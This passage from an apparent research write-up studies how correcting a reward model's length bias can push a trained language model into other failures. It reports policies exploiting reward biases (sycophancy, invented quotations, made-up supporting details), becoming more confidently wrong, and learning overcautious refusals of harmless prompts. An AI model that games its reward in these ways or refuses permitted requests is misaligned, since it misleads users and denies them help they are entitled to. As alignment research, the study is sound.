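| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Each row describes a different starting model. The reward model, the correction and the fixed test answers are the same in every row, so any score calculated from those answers is also the same. Adding more answers or attributes to the test doesn't help, nor does knowing the true quality of every answer.

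The harmful substitution row resembles the penalty experiment. Longer answers from that starting model are less confident and more often correct, so a policy no longer rewarded for length becomes more confident and less often correct. The weight on confidence in the score stays at 1 after the correction, and confidence rises because the reward for length had been holding it down. Lamparth and colleagues instead describe substitution as redirected optimization pressure. They expect that the reward's preference for confidence had more influence on the penalized policies in the real experiment, but they did not test this.

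Tests that only check rankings also can't detect changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the ranking stays the same, but the policy behaves as if β had doubled.

The impossibility result has an exception. If the test answers come from the starting model and β is known, a developer can weight each answer by e^(s/β), where s is the answer's score, once with the original scores and once with the corrected ones. The weighted averages estimate how the two trained policies would behave. These estimates become unreliable when training favors answers that the starting model rarely writes, because the sample contains few of them.

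Fixed tests are still useful, though not conclusive. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the resulting policies under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO.

According to a companion theorem, measuring the answers of both trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is nearly true by definition, since the outcomes are defined in terms of those measurements. The developer still needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of the attributes that might change.

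### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two length corrections with the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study. One, from Huang and colleagues, adjusts scores after the reward model has produced them. The other, which several of the same researchers had developed, removes a length direction from the model's activations. Each reward model chose the best of 64 answers written by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

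The table shows how often a judge preferred the answer chosen with the correction to the one chosen without it, after adjusting for length. A value below 50% means the correction made the choice worse.

| Reward model | Score adjustment | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% |
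| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The score adjustment significantly helped two reward models and significantly hurt two. Removing the direction helped four and hurt the AllenAI model. These results would have been hard to predict from the usual check, since the score adjustment had almost eliminated the overall correlation between reward and length.

The length bias that remained among answers to the same prompt also depended on the kind of prompt. The score adjustment left the four newer reward models favoring shorter answers on AlpacaEval but longer solutions on school mathematics problems. On the mathematics problems, all four depended more on length than they had before the adjustment, and the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

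Most of the differences in win rate are small, and the length adjustment behind them is imperfect. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the answer length requested. They didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or any other spurious attribute in the chosen answers. The re-test shows that a correction can pass the usual check and still do harm, but it can't distinguish substitution from overcorrection.

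### Thirty methods

The researchers then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, including many of the methods described earlier. They looked for evidence that a correction had improved the trained policy without changing other spurious attributes.

- In five works, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the re-test above.
- Twelve others reported better policies but did not measure enough other attributes to rule out substitution.
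- The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

None of the 30 measured a trained policy's confidence. Srivastava and colleagues came closer than most because they tracked both length and refusals. With Crome, best-of-N chose refusals to harmless prompts 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than with the uncorrected reward model.

The survey shows how rarely researchers look for substitution, so it can't indicate how often substitution happens. Many of the twelve methods with better policies may have succeeded outright.

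### Length and agreement

A length penalty could also change how often a model agrees with users, if agreeing and disagreeing take different numbers of words. To find out, Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 replies from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model labeled whether each reply endorsed what the poster had done.

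Endorsing replies were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after accounting for differences between models and posts, which makes sense because telling people they were wrong usually requires an explanation. At about four characters per token, a penalty of λ = 8 would favor the endorsing reply by roughly 2.5 points.

Yet the penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy in the training experiment. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the starting model already gave in so often that there was little room for an increase. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the unpenalized policy still kept 42% of its correct answers when challenged.

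A better explanation may be that the two tests measure different behavior. Endorsing someone's conduct can make a reply a paragraph shorter, while keeping a factual answer takes about as many words as changing it. The Reddit result also depends on the measure used. When the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on the same posts, siding with the author had no reliable relationship with the length of the open-ended reply.

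Agreement doesn't always go with brevity, either. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which training a policy to exploit a reward model's bias toward long answers also made it exploit the bias toward sycophantic ones more, and vice versa. In that setting, a length penalty might reduce sycophancy. The training experiment could have missed a small effect in either direction, since its estimates have margins of about 6 points.

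### Beyond one small model

The penalty experiment used one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. It trained small add-on weights for 600 steps instead of updating the whole model. A larger model might learn to cut padding and keep its hedges, or find other ways to exploit the reward. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a commercial assistant.

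Other work makes the general mechanism more believable, though it involves a different attribute. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of length penalty to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusal. They gave examples of this but didn't compare refusal rates with those of a policy trained without the penalty.

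Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) found a similar shift in a reward model. When they reweighted its training pairs to reduce bias, its accuracy on one group of easy safety comparisons fell by 44 points. They traced the fall to pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. With less weight on those pairs, the model probably learned to favor short refusals of harmless requests. Lamparth and colleagues note that this could be either substitution or overcorrection.

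### What to measure after a correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend several additions to the usual tests:

- Use the corrected reward in best-of-N or a short training run, and compare the resulting answers with those from the uncorrected reward.
- Report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality, and measure quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria.
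- Repeat the comparison with at least two starting models from different families.
- Report how much the reward scores vary before and after the correction, because a change in scale acts like a change in β.
- If quality falls, try the correction at partial strength. If some partial strength improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed useful information.

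Their own experiment meets only some of these standards because it used a single starting model. Its λ = 4 runs are a rough test of partial strength, and trivia accuracy in those runs was no better than without a penalty.

A developer who followed every recommendation could still conclude only that the measured attributes had not changed. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for unknown biases in the same Skywork reward model. Of 17 candidate attributes, they found 10 that the reward model favored and a strong language-model judge disfavored, including triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official and made-up supporting details. A policy could learn any of these without a noticeable change in the length, confidence or sycophancy of its responses.
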